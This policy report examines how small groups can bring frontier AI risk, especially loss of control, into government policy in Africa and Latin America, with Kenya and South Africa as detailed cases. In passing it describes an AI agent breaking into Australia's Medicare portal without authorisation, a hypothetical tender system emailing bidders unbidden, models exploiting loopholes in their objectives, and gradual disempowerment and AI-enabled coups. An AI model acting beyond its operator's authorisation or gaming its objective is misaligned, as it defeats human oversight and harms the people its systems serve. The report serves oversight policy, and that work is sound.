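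The researchers add two tests to separate severe AI risks from others. The first, amplification, requires that the harm would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI. This is hard to show. The massacres they used to calibrate their death toll all happened without frontier AI, so a sceptic could say that the faction in the example would have found another way to incite people. The second, suddenness, requires that the harm arrive fast enough to look like a break with what came before. A thousand deaths spread over ten years would fail this test, and so would the gradual loss of call-centre jobs. A development ministry may worry about that kind of slow loss, but the researchers deliberately leave it out because they think it needs different methods.

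They also concede that their method, which works back from known disasters, is poor at finding entirely new kinds of harm. An AI system escaping human control would be one such harm.

### Methods for a government with few experts

The researchers build threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how harm could happen, using methods suited to the conditions many African governments face.

| Condition | Main method | How it works |
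|---|---|---|
| Little money | Reference class forecasting | Look up what happened in comparable events, such as health emergencies or infrastructure failures, then adjust for what is new about AI |
| Poor internet access | Scenario planning | Describe several plausible futures, including harm that reaches people offline, and see which policies would work in each |
| Few technical experts | Structured expert elicitation | AI specialists, often abroad, estimate what models can do; local health, security and infrastructure experts estimate what would follow |
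| Weak state institutions | System-theoretic process analysis | Map the people, sensors and rules that keep a system under control and look for the points where control would fail |
| Serious conflict | Hybrid threat modelling | Combine several methods and include grievances, outside support for armed groups and distrust of the security forces |

Expert elicitation is probably the most useful of these methods for a group that wants a ministry's attention, because it needs knowledge from local officials that no foreign laboratory can provide. The organisers test the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to the judgements of those who do well. A public health official can take part without knowing how a language model works.

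The advice for weak states is less convincing. Ireri and colleagues acknowledge that process analysis takes a lot of resources and a good knowledge of the system, yet they recommend it to the governments that have the least of both. Its main lesson is easier to apply. Where power cuts and dropped connections are common, a safeguard that depends on a person stepping in will often fail, so the system should stop safely by itself. An official can write that requirement into a procurement contract without doing the full analysis.

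The researchers estimate that the hardware needed to test the largest open models costs $40,000 to $300,000, even second-hand. They suggest using small models for most of the work and the largest ones only for difficult cases. Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, helps with the engineering but includes no African-language data.

### Misalignment in Lagos and London

In the frontier-risk literature, loss of control usually results from misalignment, which is an AI system's failure to follow the intentions of the people who made or use it. Ireri and colleagues concluded that misalignment probably could not take a distinctively African form.

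The researchers went through the parts of a machine-learning system in turn. The mathematics of training is the same everywhere, so a model that learns to exploit a loophole in its objective will do so in Lagos as it would in London. Developers in Africa also use the same model designs as everyone else. The data differ because preferences, languages and living conditions differ, but the researchers treat African and Western data as overlapping samples of one human range. On this view, unfamiliar conditions can expose a model's existing faults but do not create new kinds of fault.

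The argument is theoretical, and no experiment in the paper tests it. It is still a useful check on advocates, who have an incentive to invent local versions of global dangers. But it also makes it harder to explain why a ministry in Nairobi should spend its own money on misalignment. The best remaining reason is that a model may behave worst in languages and situations its developers never tried, so tests in those conditions could find faults that matter everywhere. A science ministry might fund these tests as research, but a digital economy ministry would probably want a foreign partner to pay.

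### Widening the meaning of safety

In the African agenda paper, Segun and colleagues start from a much broader definition of AI safety that covers serious threats to both people and the environment. They adopt the categories of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review that governments commissioned, which sorts risks into malicious use, malfunction and effects on society as a whole. They then fill the categories with African cases:

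- **Elections:** AI-altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 elections. OpenAI banned accounts in Ghana that a self-described youth organisation had used to write comments around the presidential election.
- **Labour:** Call centres and other outsourced services bring Ghana about $200 million, and they are among the jobs most open to automation. The World Economic Forum expects India and sub-Saharan Africa to supply about two-thirds of new entrants to the workforce in the coming years.
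- **Language:** Developers train their models mostly on Western data, so the models are less reliable for people who speak other languages or live in other conditions.
- **Climate and waste:** Data centres need water in countries that are already short of it, and the turnover of hardware adds to the electronic waste that informal workers take apart. Only 11 African countries have a law or policy on such waste.

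A minister can recognise all of these risks without accepting any forecast about superhuman machines. The risks also give labour, health, environment and electoral officials a reason to attend the same meeting, which is useful where the digital ministry is weak.

The evidence is uneven. The estimate of training's carbon emissions comes from a study published by 2020, before any of today's models existed. Several of the cases, including police face recognition in Uganda and Meta's moderation of posts about Ethiopia, involve older or narrower systems than frontier AI. The 26.8 per cent figure for African states active on safety comes from data collected between 2021 and 2023 for an index category called "Safety, Accuracy and Reliability", which counted a state even if it only had a digital plan calling for dependable AI systems.

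Segun and colleagues' five-part action plan calls for AI policy that protects the human rights of the most vulnerable, an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, early warning systems with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum. The forum would have a mandate of at least ten years, publish an annual report on risks and incidents, and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of member states. The forum is the easiest of the five proposals to make because the African Union's AI strategy already calls for an annual conference on AI safety.

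The human rights pillar may be awkward for the governments it addresses. Segun and colleagues write that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition, and they list government surveillance among the risks. A ministry that wants to buy surveillance cameras may prefer to discuss deepfakes instead.

A broad definition also has drawbacks for frontier-risk groups. Segun and colleagues include existential risk in theirs, and one of their headings contains the phrase "loss of control", but the text below it is about autonomous drones, mercenaries who use AI without oversight, and armed groups that might capture AI-enabled weapons. In each case a person has the weapon and chooses how to use it. These are serious dangers on a continent with so many wars, but they are different from an AI system that acts against everyone's instructions. A reader who searched the document for the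 phrase would wrongly conclude that it covers that risk.

### Loss of control as a form of dependency

The 5 per cent yardstick excludes slow harm, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that slow harm could end in catastrophe. People influence economies, cultures and governments partly through votes and purchases, and partly because those systems need human workers and taxpayers. As AI takes over more labour and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. For example, a government that is funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens whose wages it no longer taxes. This can happen without a machine seizing power. Making each AI system obey its owner would not be enough to prevent it, because owners would still be competing to replace people.

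Officials in countries that depend on oil revenue will recognise the point about taxes. The argument also suggests steps that a government without an AI laboratory can take. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this scenario as gradual loss of control, in which small disruptions accumulate until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. In its example, widespread use of capable AI leads to lost jobs, and then to people being unable to afford to live. Most of the remedies come late in that chain, in how a society adopts AI and whether it meets people's basic needs. A ministry in Lima has far more power over these areas of labour and social policy than over training runs in California.

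Latin American economists have argued since the mid-twentieth century that countries that export raw materials and import technology tend to stay dependent on those that do the reverse. Frontier AI fits this pattern. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run it, and nearly every other state uses it through cloud services and programming interfaces. Such a state can lose access to the best models for defending its networks while attackers still have models almost as good. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) treats artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with broadly human-level abilities, as a stress test of existing inequalities. It takes no position on how soon such a system might arrive, which should help with officials who distrust forecasts.

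In 2026 a Brazilian researcher connected these two lines of thought through *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism. Brazilian modernists of the 1920s, including the poet Oswald de Andrade, used the word for the idea that artists should consume European culture and make something new from it, rather than copy or reject it. Applied to AI safety, this means adapting American and British laboratories' methods to Brazil, in the hope of also changing the global field. The researcher contrasts this with sending talented people to institutions abroad or building a separate set of national models.

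The researcher's best example is MiJaBench, a test that a group at the Federal University of Goiás built in English and Portuguese. MiJaBench used red-teaming, a standard frontier-safety method, and found that how often a model refused harmful requests could change sharply with the minority group they targeted. People who speak Portuguese and know Brazilian prejudices are better placed to find such faults than testers in London. This gives a government a reason to fund safety research that doesn't depend on foreign charity.

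The researcher claims that gradual disempowerment describes the same dynamic as dependency over a longer period, so a country need not choose between worrying about superintelligence and worrying about sovereignty. This is only partly right. In dependency theory, somebody in a richer country keeps the power that a poorer one loses. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, the people of the richer country eventually lose their influence too.

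A Brazilian model that replaced Brazilian workers would weaken citizens' hold on their government as surely as an American one would, so owning more of the technology, the usual answer to dependency, would not solve this problem. A race among governments to build national AI could even make it happen faster. Regional ownership also doesn't guarantee safety work. The Brazilian researcher looked for systematic safety evaluations of LatamGPT, an open model coordinated from Chile and trained on regional data, and found none. Another recent Brazilian essay uses the same image of cannibalism to argue for public purchasing power, monetary sovereignty and Latin American cooperation. An industry ministry could adopt that whole programme without any interest in AI safety.

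Frontier risk is easier to restate in a ministry's terms when the fear is that a few people will misuse AI. *AI enabled coups will happen first in developing countries*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that small groups will first take power with frontier systems in countries that use the technology but don't produce it, because the safeguards that protect people in the producing countries don't cover people there. A foreign ministry or an intelligence service would probably find this more relevant than a digital economy ministry would.

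Critics within AI safety doubt gradual disempowerment for other reasons. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sympathetic reply, argues that these scenarios still depend on misaligned AI and are much less worrying than systems that actively seek power. If so, a group that brings only the gradual version to a ministry leaves out the greater danger. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual accounts share the assumption that AI will keep advancing without interruption. An official who doubts that can still accept the argument about dependency, which relies only on technology that exists today.

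### Checking whether loss of control is still there

A practical way to check a document that restates frontier risk for a ministry is to consider whether any measure it proposes would detect an AI system acting against its operator's instructions, or limit what that system could do, when nobody involved means any harm. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal is a real case to test the measures against.

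The 5 per cent yardstick would miss this incident because the agent caused almost no damage, far less than any threshold set as a share of GDP and less than California's $1 billion. A threshold based on damage is crossed only after loss of control has become a disaster. The advice that systems should stop safely when supervision fails works better, because it concerns what a system can do while nobody is watching. A group that uses the work of Ireri and colleagues should keep that advice even if it cuts the rest for length.

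Most measures on the African agenda would miss the agent. The early warning systems are meant to detect deepfakes and incitement, and public education would not have helped the staff who ran the portal. The proposed safety institute might have helped, because Segun and colleagues want it to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Its other tasks include testing local models, fighting misinformation and advising regulators, all of which are cheaper and produce results that a minister can announce. A government could therefore easily cut the frontier work in the first difficult budget and keep the institute open under the same name.

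When a group presents frontier risk as a problem of dependency, it can ask whether the minister would still worry if his own government owned the AI system. If not, the conversation is about sovereignty, and the group should not report to its funders that the ministry has taken up loss of control. If he would also want to know who could switch off a government-owned system, loss of control is still under discussion.

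One way to keep it in any of these documents is a reporting rule based on how AI systems behave. A ministry that already plans to collect reports of AI-enabled fraud or clinical errors could add a category for any case in which an AI system acted without its operator's authorisation, whatever the damage. The ministry would not need to take a view on superintelligence, and the rule would have covered the Medicare breach. Without some limit, it would also bring in thousands of trivial reports about chatbots, more than a regulator with three staff could read. A sensible first version would apply only to systems that can act on government networks, payment systems or the power grid.

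## Choosing a way into government and measuring the access gained

To get a rule requiring agencies to report AI systems that act without authorisation, a group needs to find an official willing to write it. Small groups have seven common ways to reach one. In each, someone else decides whether to grant access, often for reasons that have little to do with AI risk. The costs in the table are rough estimates for a group with a handful of staff.

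| Channel | Who controls entry | Cost to a small group | What it can change | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public comment | The ministry that opens the consultation | A week or two of writing | The wording of an existing draft | No reply, or the ministry drops the draft |
| Training for officials | The officials' superiors and whoever pays | Months of preparation, plus venue and travel | What officials know and whom they call later | Trainees move to other posts |
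| Seat on a drafting committee | The minister or a senior official | Months of time, often unpaid | Definitions and priorities before publication | The member lends a name to a text that others wrote |
| Evidence to a legislature | The committee's chair and staff | A week for a paper, more for a hearing | Questions to ministers, amendments, budgets | An election or a scandal changes the agenda |
| Disaster-risk office | The agency's director | Several months of joint work on scenarios | The national risk register and emergency plans | The new entry has no budget and no owner |
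| Summit delegation | The foreign ministry or the organisers | Flights, a hotel and a fortnight's work | A line in the country's statement | The government settled its position weeks before |
| Event with a foreign embassy | The embassy | A few days, often little money | A first meeting with a minister | A photograph and no second meeting |

### Written comments on a draft

Public comment is the only one of the seven routes normally open to anyone, but the ministry still sets the subject and the timetable. When South Africa published its draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (2026) gave the public 60 days to comment and warned that it might ignore late submissions.

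Solly Malatsi, the minister, withdrew South Africa's draft AI policy on 26 April, before the 60-day comment period had ended, because its reference list contained fictitious sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The department then appointed seven experts to review the document, and planned to take a new version to cabinet by November and publish it for comment in January 2027, according to Zawya's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). Malatsi also told parliament that much of the policy's content had not faced significant challenge. A group with a half-written submission could therefore reasonably expect most of the content to return, and could send its comments to the panel without waiting for January.

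Sometimes the difficulty comes earlier, in getting hold of a proposed policy. In its comments on South Africa's proposed policy framework, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, complained that the public could not easily obtain the document.

### Training officials: Qhala Trust's masterclasses

A trainer has officials' attention for hours, while a written comment may get a few minutes from one official. Qhala Trust, a Nairobi organisation that works on digital policy, ran a series called AI 101 Masterclasses in Lagos, Pretoria and Nairobi between late 2025 and early 2026. Each programme drew 30 to 60 people from ministries, regulators, legislatures and other public bodies, according to Mucha's *Implementing AI Literacy Programs for Policymakers*. Wamicha (2026) writes in *Inclusive AI Governance* that the organisers aimed for 40 per cent of participants to be women.

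An earlier Nairobi session, in April 2025, admitted only approved applicants, according to Casure Concierge's *Building Responsible and Inclusive AI Governance in Africa* (2025). Qubit Hub's event page, *AI 101 Masterclass for Policymakers*, lists six free hours of case studies and group discussion, plus a certificate from Qhala and Apolitical, a company that trains public servants online.

Abiero's *Ethical AI Governance for African Policymakers* describes what the later groups did. In Lagos they planned AI traffic control for the state transport ministry. In Pretoria they rated the risk of seven possible government uses of AI. They rated checking the population register for visa fraud, screening public tenders and monitoring prisoners' communications as high risk, and finding leaks in water pipes as low to moderate. The Nairobi session drew on Ubuntu, an African philosophy of interdependence,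 and treated data as held in common by a community.

Frontier risk is not among the topics. Abiero lists five risks: biased algorithms, foreign firms extracting African data and labour, misinformation, data centres' use of water and power, and job losses. Wamicha adds privacy and surveillance. The closest topic to loss of control is a lesson from Lagos that people remain responsible for using a model safely, however intelligent it is. The briefs are summaries, so a speaker may have mentioned biological attack or an escaped agent, but nothing suggests that Qhala taught either.

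That was probably a sensible choice, because Mucha found that many of the officials could not at first tell AI from automation or digitisation, and that technical vocabulary confused them. A frontier-risk group would do better to add a scenario to an exercise like the one in Pretoria than to give a lecture on misalignment. For example, the system that screens tenders could start emailing bidders without instructions, and the participants would have to decide who may switch it off and who must be told.

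The evidence that the classes worked is weak. Mucha calls interactive teaching "significantly more effective" than lectures, but the judgement rests on facilitators' observations and participants' feedback, with no test of what officials knew before and after. The team's draft plan for publicising the results, Qhala Trust's *Dissemination Plan for Policy and Advocacy Briefs*, aims partly to influence policy dialogue. It would track downloads, email opens, social media reach, attendance at an online briefing and comments from policymakers. Most of these measures would not show whether the classes had led a ministry to rewrite its AI strategy.

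A small group that wants to run its own course would also compete with well-funded programmes. The Star's *Q academy to train public servants in AI* (2025) reported that Apolitical, in a deal with Qhala, promised African policymakers 500 places on its platform. UNESCO and the UN's telecoms agency used European Union money to bring 30 officials from 20 countries to Nairobi for four days in May 2026, according to the Joint SDG Fund (2026). Ghana runs a national masterclass for deputy directors and their equivalents, which had reached its second intake by March 2026, according to TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026). Supplying an hour of material to one of these programmes costs much less than competing with them, and they already have officials attending.

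### Committees, parliaments and risk offices

Governments use words like "co-creation" for very different degrees of involvement. Nigeria developed its AI strategy through a four-day workshop in April 2024, followed by public feedback, expert reviews and online sessions until January 2025, according to the OECD. A participant might have written a paragraph of the strategy or only put sticky notes on a wall. South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies launched a national forum of researchers, engineers, public servants and companies "to co-create a shared vision" (*Communications and Digital Technologies on launch of national AI stakeholder forum*). The seven-member panel it set up after the withdrawal has a much more specific job, which is to recommend what to revise or remove and to replace the bad citations.

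A real drafting seat is worth more than any number of forums, because the definitions can still be changed. But a member who has signed the committee's text will find it awkward to criticise in public, even if the committee cut every mention of frontier risk. The seat also usually belongs to a person rather than the group, so the group can lose it when one employee changes jobs.

Legislatures generally have less control over a policy document, which the executive writes, but they can make a ministry answer questions. On 25 May 2026, Parliament of South Africa (2026) announced that its communications committee would ask the department the next day to account for the withdrawn draft. At the meeting, the department gave its January 2027 target and confirmed that it had suspended two officials. Outsiders might otherwise have waited months to learn that target. A group can write three good questions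 for the minister in an afternoon, and these suit committee members who have no time for a long paper. However, the committee met because of fake citations, and a question about loss of control would have had to compete with the scandal for attention.

Disaster-risk offices already plan for rare events that could kill many people, so a frontier-risk group has less to explain there. They also use the terms hazard, vulnerability and exposure, which Ireri and colleagues apply to AI. But they may have no staff who understand software, and a flood during the project will take everyone's attention. Groups in Latin America have tried to get AI into national risk registers, which matters most where the register determines who must write a plan.

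### Summits and embassies

At the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, Lesotho's deputy prime minister aligned the country with the statements of the Group of 77 and China and of the Africa Group, then added some of his government's own observations (Government of Lesotho, *Country Statement of the Kingdom of Lesotho*, 2026). Anyone in Maseru who wanted to change Lesotho's position would have had to start well before July, and dozens of other governments would have been negotiating most of it.

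In Global Network Initiative's *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?*, a participant from Nepal credits MAP-AI for their trip to Geneva. The Initiative runs MAP-AI with a law university in Delhi to widen participation in AI governance. Sponsorship like this lets a person attend meetings but does not put them on the national delegation, so groups should report attendance and delegation membership separately.

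An embassy can attract officials whom a small group could not attract by itself. The closest example is the launch of Nigeria's AI Collective, which a guest from the American consulate attended. TechCabal reports that the federal minister and the Lagos state commissioner for innovation also attended, though nothing in the coverage shows that the consulate invited either politician. The drawback is that officials may mistake the group's message for the embassy's. A warning about frontier AI delivered at a British diplomat's residence can sound like British policy, and the group cannot correct that impression if nobody mentions it.

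Some survey evidence can help a group choosing between these channels decide what to ask for. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, 2026), a student project at Geneva's Graduate Institute, reports a survey of and interviews with experts on AI governance. The experts trusted academics and civil society most but thought these groups lacked the power to shape results. They considered cooperation most feasible on training, incident reporting and shared ways of classifying risks. These are opinions about what governments would accept, not evidence of what they have accepted, but they favour the modest requests that a small group can make.

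### A five-step scale

Groups tend to describe all of this as "engaging policymakers", so the scale below separates the cases. The scale is original to this report, and no funder or evaluator has adopted it.

| Step | What has happened | Evidence to ask for | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The group speaks where officials are present | The programme and the names of officials who came | Access |
| 2 | Officials consult the group, or the group trains them | An invitation from the ministry, or its attendance list | Access |
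| 3 | A member of the group sits where officials draft text | An appointment letter or minutes | Access |
| 4 | The group's proposal appears in an official text | Drafts from before and after | Influence, if it passes the tests below |
| 5 | The government gives the proposal staff, money or legal force | A budget line, a filled post or a rule in the gazette | Influence, if it passes the tests below |

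A group needs two scores, one for its work overall and one for frontier risk. Qhala reached step 2 on AI governance and has no score on frontier risk, which it did not set out to teach. A frontier-risk group that reaches step 3 by advising on language data should not tell its donors that it has the same access on catastrophic risk. On the same scale, South Africa's stakeholder forum is step 2 and its review panel is step 3.

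The steps can happen out of order. An official may copy a paragraph from a paper whose authors never met anyone in the ministry, which would be step 4 without steps 1 to 3. The scale also misses some successes. If a committee member talks colleagues out of a bad clause, the final text won't show it, and the only evidence is an earlier draft or the memory of people who were there.

### Four tests of attribution

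Influence here means a change that would not have happened without the group. Evaluators cannot rerun the drafting of a policy with the group left out, so they look for traces of its influence, a method political scientists call process tracing. They break the claimed influence into steps, check the record for the traces each step should have left, and ask whether the same traces would exist if the claim were false.

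1. **Order of dates.** The group must have made the proposal before it appeared in any official draft.
2. **Match of wording.** The official text should share something distinctive with the proposal, such as an unusual definition, an odd threshold or even a mistake.
3. **Rival sources.** The evaluator checks whether the ministry could have taken the idea from UNESCO, the African Union, the EU's AI Act, a consultant or another submission.
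4. **Acknowledgement by officials.** Someone who worked on the text confirms where the passage came from, preferably in writing and without the group in the room.

These tests carry different weight. The order of dates is what the political scientist Stephen Van Evera called a "hoop test", which rules out a claim that fails it but gives little support to one that passes. A distinctive match of wording is closer to his "smoking gun" test. It strongly supports a claim, but its absence hardly counts against the claim because officials usually rewrite what they borrow.

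A group's unusual phrase in a ministry's clause is weaker evidence of the group's influence if the ministry could have taken it from another source. In an invented example, an evaluator starts with a 10 per cent belief that the group caused the clause, which is odds of 1 to 9. A ministry that borrowed from the group would keep the phrase half the time, and one that did not would come up with it one time in fifty. The phrase is then 25 times more likely to appear if the group caused the clause, so the odds become 25 to 9, or about 74 per cent. But if the phrase is also in a UNESCO document the ministry is using, it might appear half the time without the group, and the belief stays at 10 per cent. This second case is common because small groups and ministries read the same international documents.

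Officials' own accounts can also mislead, because a polite official may thank every visitor for a "valuable contribution" and a proud one may deny that outsiders wrote anything. Even when a claim passes all four tests, the evidence often shows only that the group helped. The evaluator John Mayne developed contribution analysis for cases where several causes work together and none can be isolated. A group that can show it contributed, but not that its work was necessary, should claim only that it contributed.

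Measuring access is much easier if a group prepares for it. The group can post its submission publicly on the day it sends it, save each official draft as it appears, and include one precise proposal that nobody else is making, so that it can look for that proposal in later drafts. A reporting category for unauthorised actions by AI systems would work well for this.

### Whether a single submission can shape a ministry's view

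*Why Engaging with Global Majority AI Policy Matters* (Podar, 2025) argues that a single well-argued submission can shape how a ministry sees AI risks. Podar posted it in July 2025 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, after spending six to eight months on recommendations for governments and public bodies, including those of Chile, Lesotho and Malaysia. Some of the consultations drew fewer than ten submissions. One policy document contained the mistaken assumption that only European countries could join the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

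These are good reasons to write. Someone will probably read a submission that is one of nine, and a ministry that has misread a treaty needs correcting. But the post shows only an opportunity for influence, and gives no example of a ministry that changed its text or its view afterwards.

Podar's account can be partly checked for Lesotho. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American non-profit, lists comments on the second draft of Lesotho's AI policy, dated 20 March 2025, among the submissions published with its *Statement to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2025). Podar does not name CAIDP, so this may not be the submission Podar worked on, but the date fits when Podar was working on it.

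The dates weaken any claim of influence but do not rule it out. About two weeks earlier, the communications minister, Nthati Moorosi, had presented the policy as "newly developed and validated", according to the Government of Lesotho's *Lesotho's AI Vision Takes Center Stage at Ministerial Round Table* (2025). But the ministry did not publish the final policy until 17 August 2026, according to CADE's *Lesotho moves from AI policy to national strategy and digital infrastructure planning* (2026), so there were 17 months in which it could have changed.

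There is no public evidence that CAIDP's submission changed the policy, which had many other possible influences. Moorosi chaired the African Union's committee of communications ministers, and the UN helped run the workshop on the strategy that follows the policy. Someone could settle much of the question in a day or two by comparing the second draft with the final text and asking the ministry about each change that matches CAIDP's comments.

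South Africa offers a better example of one outside text influencing a ministry, though the text came from a news site. In April 2026, News24 exposed invented references in the draft that the department's own checks had missed. The minister withdrew the draft because of them, and said so publicly and to parliament. The case passes all four tests, but it did not change how the department thinks about AI risk. It worked partly because the error was easy to verify and everyone could read about it. A group that finds a plain factual mistake in a draft, such as a misread treaty, has a better chance of a visible result than one that sends ten pages on why the ministry should worry more.

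## Working on AI policy in Kenya

Between January 2025 and September 2026, Kenya published a national AI strategy, took up an AI bill in the Senate, drafted an AI policy and formed a Cabinet committee on AI. ILINA works in the same city as the ministry in charge, so it had several chances to use the channels open to a small group. Other organisations appear repeatedly in the public documents on these processes, but ILINA does not.

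### How ILINA became an AI safety group

By 2024 ILINA had run its seminar and fellowship twice and still covered several global risks. Recent graduates could apply to work on AI governance, technical alignment, animal welfare, or pandemics and biological risk. ILINA's suggested next steps for alumni included a programme that trains animal advocates. Fellows attended the seminar from June to August, then spent September to November on a research project with a mentor.

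A year later the seminar covered only AI. Abungu's *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* set out nine weeks on AI safety governance and three on research methods. Participants began with how a computer works, and by the third week they were discussing whether frontier AI could cause a catastrophe. They then studied company safety policies, audits, control of computing power and legal liability. One week dealt with how much evidence a government should need before it imposes stricter rules, and who should have to supply it.

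Abungu told participants that he would refer most often to the United States and the European Union. They had to read long sections of the EU's AI Act, while the CIGI paper he co-wrote on why poorer countries should care was optional. None of the nine governance weeks is about Kenyan or African law. Someone who finished the course would be well prepared for a fellowship in Britain but would still have to learn how a ministry in Nairobi drafts a policy.

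ILINA's stated aims for policy work changed too. In its 2025 call, ILINA asked for research on how to make governments in the global south "more concerned about the existential risks that highly capable AI could pose", and on how those governments could steer AI development towards safety. Its only example of an influential government was India.

ILINA's fifth call, online by March 2026, no longer mentioned existential risk. ILINA now wanted projects that guide African policymakers, reasoning that these policymakers increasingly see a need for AI policy themselves. Its focus had shifted from governments not being worried enough in 2025 to what policies they should write a year later. The second kind of research would be more useful to an official drafting a policy.

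It is hard to tell whether ILINA has changed its view of governments or only the way it describes its work. The guidance still has to serve AI safety aims. Fellows can also study whether whistleblower laws protect an employee who warns of an unlikely catastrophe, or test how people could misuse models for persuasion, surveillance or biological attack. A call for applications shows what ILINA hoped to receive, which may differ from what its fellows wrote.

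Another of ILINA's topics was how a country that borrows from EU law on AI should adapt it to its own capacity and safety goals. Kenya's AI bill takes a risk-based approach in line with the EU's Act, according to CIO Africa, so a fellow who took up that question could have applied it to the bill.

### The draft strategy of January 2025

The ministry of ICT released a draft of its national AI strategy to the public in January 2025. The Kenya ICT Action Network (KICTANet), a policy think tank that brings together companies, activists and officials, shared it with its followers. The post, *Contribute to the Draft Kenya AI Strategy 2025*, reproduced the draft's objectives and projects, so anyone can compare them with the final text of March 2025. By then the ministry had held interviews, focus groups, town halls and an online survey, according to the OECD.

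Most governments thank "stakeholders" and leave it there. The annex to the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) has names, and it is the best single piece of evidence on access in Kenya:

- The working group had 24 members. Diana Nyakundi came from Research ICT Africa and Florence Ogonjo from CIPIT, the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Others came from Safaricom, Microsoft, the bankers' association, two law firms, the Tony Blair Institute and the defence ministry. Four worked for GIZ, the German government's aid agency.
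- Seven technical experts included Melissa Omino of CIPIT, who was the legal expert.
- The steering committee had eight members, seven from the ministry and one from GIZ.
- Nine organisations ran the town halls. One was Qhala, the name behind the AI 101 masterclasses for officials.

None of these lists includes ILINA, KICTANet, the Special Envoy on Technology or CIPESA, a policy organisation for East and Southern Africa. The ministry also thanked unnamed interviewees and focus group participants, who may have included someone from ILINA. The CIGI paper had come out a month before the draft, which would have suited ILINA, but it is unknown whether anyone sent the paper to the working group.

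Officials already knew to call CIPIT when they needed a lawyer for the strategy, and this had little to do with its views on risk. A year earlier, CIPIT and KICTANet were both supporting bodies in the 2023 to 2027 reform plan that Kenya submitted to the Open Government Partnership, an international scheme in which governments commit to greater openness. The plan covered AI among other subjects.

Being on the list is strong evidence that someone had a seat on the working group, but it doesn't show what they contributed. The strategy includes commitments to an AI policy and, later, an AI law. CIPIT's lawyers may have written those commitments or made only minor edits to them. Finding out would require the working group's drafts.

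### The Senate's AI bill

By April 2026 an AI bill was before the Senate. It would create an independent AI Commissioner to audit systems and assess risks, and an advisory committee with members from government, science, business and civil society, according to EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, proposing a formal framework* (2026). The committee would advise on emerging AI risks, ethics and changes in the workforce, but it does not exist yet, so none of the groups has a seat on it.

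Several of them commented on the bill from outside. Orembo of Research ICT Africa criticised the effect the bill would have on political expression. Bowmans, a law firm with a member in the strategy's working group, asked whether the bill had come too soon. ILINA does not appear to have commented.

A frontier-risk group could still have contributed to the bill. It leaves the list of high-risk systems to later regulations, which the minister would issue on the commissioner's recommendation. EY expects the list to cover sectors such as health, finance and education. An AI agent that breaks into a government server might not fall under any of those sectors, so someone would have to propose a category for it. A one-page brief could give a senator enough to raise the issue in committee.

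### The committee writing the AI policy

Outsiders got closer to the text of the AI policy than to that of other policies, but the first claim of access was exaggerated. In June 2025 KICTANet signed an agreement with two technology companies, MindHYVE.ai and DV8 Infosystems, to develop Kenya's national AI policy together. The headline of Waweru (2025), *Kenya Partners with US AI Firms to Co-Create National AI Policy*, named Kenya as the partner, but the government had not signed the agreement. The three organisations planned a task team that would "maintain dialogue" with the authorities, which they could plan without the government's involvement.

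The official process began that November, when the ministry held a first workshop at a Nairobi hotel with KICTANet and UK International Development (TechAfrica News, 2025). A technical committee followed. According to iAfrica, the ministry leads it, KICTANet is the "lead implementing partner" and the British High Commission funds it. The iAfrica report mentions neither of the two companies. KICTANet thus went from a private agreement to a central role in the official process in about half a year. That is step 3 on the five-step scale, and running the process probably gives KICTANet more access than one ordinary seat would.

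iAfrica describes the committee's members only by sector: academia, civil society, government, start-ups and international partners. Orembo is one of them, by her own account, which gives Research ICT Africa a second drafting seat after the strategy. Whether CIPIT or ILINA has one is an open question until the ministry publishes a list. AI safety was among the subjects on which the members were to contribute expertise, so a place for someone from ILINA would have been easy to justify.

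The committee had planned to finish by June 2026. It was still holding public meetings that spring, including a national dialogue that opened on 9 March, and consultation on the full draft began on 21 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya* (2026). The ministry wanted all comments by 4 August, two weeks later. That is a short time for a group whose staff also teach, and South Africa had offered 60 days.

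Kenya's constitution requires public participation in policymaking, so the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy had to invite comments on the draft AI policy. Its *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging* (2026) told people to copy out the exact provision they disliked, write the exact words they wanted instead, and give a reason. This helps evaluators, because a group that fills in the form leaves a dated record of its proposed wording, which anyone can look for in the final policy.

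CIPESA sent comments on Kenya's draft AI policy in August, which Kambua (2026) summarises in *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*. It asked for mandatory human rights assessments of high-risk systems, and for the proposed AI Council to have the power to audit and to report directly to Parliament. It also asked for a civil society seat on the steering committee, the highest body in the draft. Finally, it pointed out that the draft commits the government to writing an AI law without acknowledging that a similar bill is already before the Senate.

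That last point is the most likely to produce a visible change, but that change would be hard to attribute to one organisation. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warned that the policy and the bill might not fit together. If the final policy mentions the bill, either organisation could have prompted it, or an official may have noticed the problem independently.

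### Who put a safety institute in the draft

The draft AI policy would create a Kenya AI Safety Institute to test and red-team models, set benchmarks and track incidents, according to Techpoint Africa's *Kenya's draft AI policy is open for public feedback*. This is the draft's most important proposal for groups working on frontier risk. A group that could show it got the institute into the draft would have reached step 4 on frontier risk as well as on AI policy in general.

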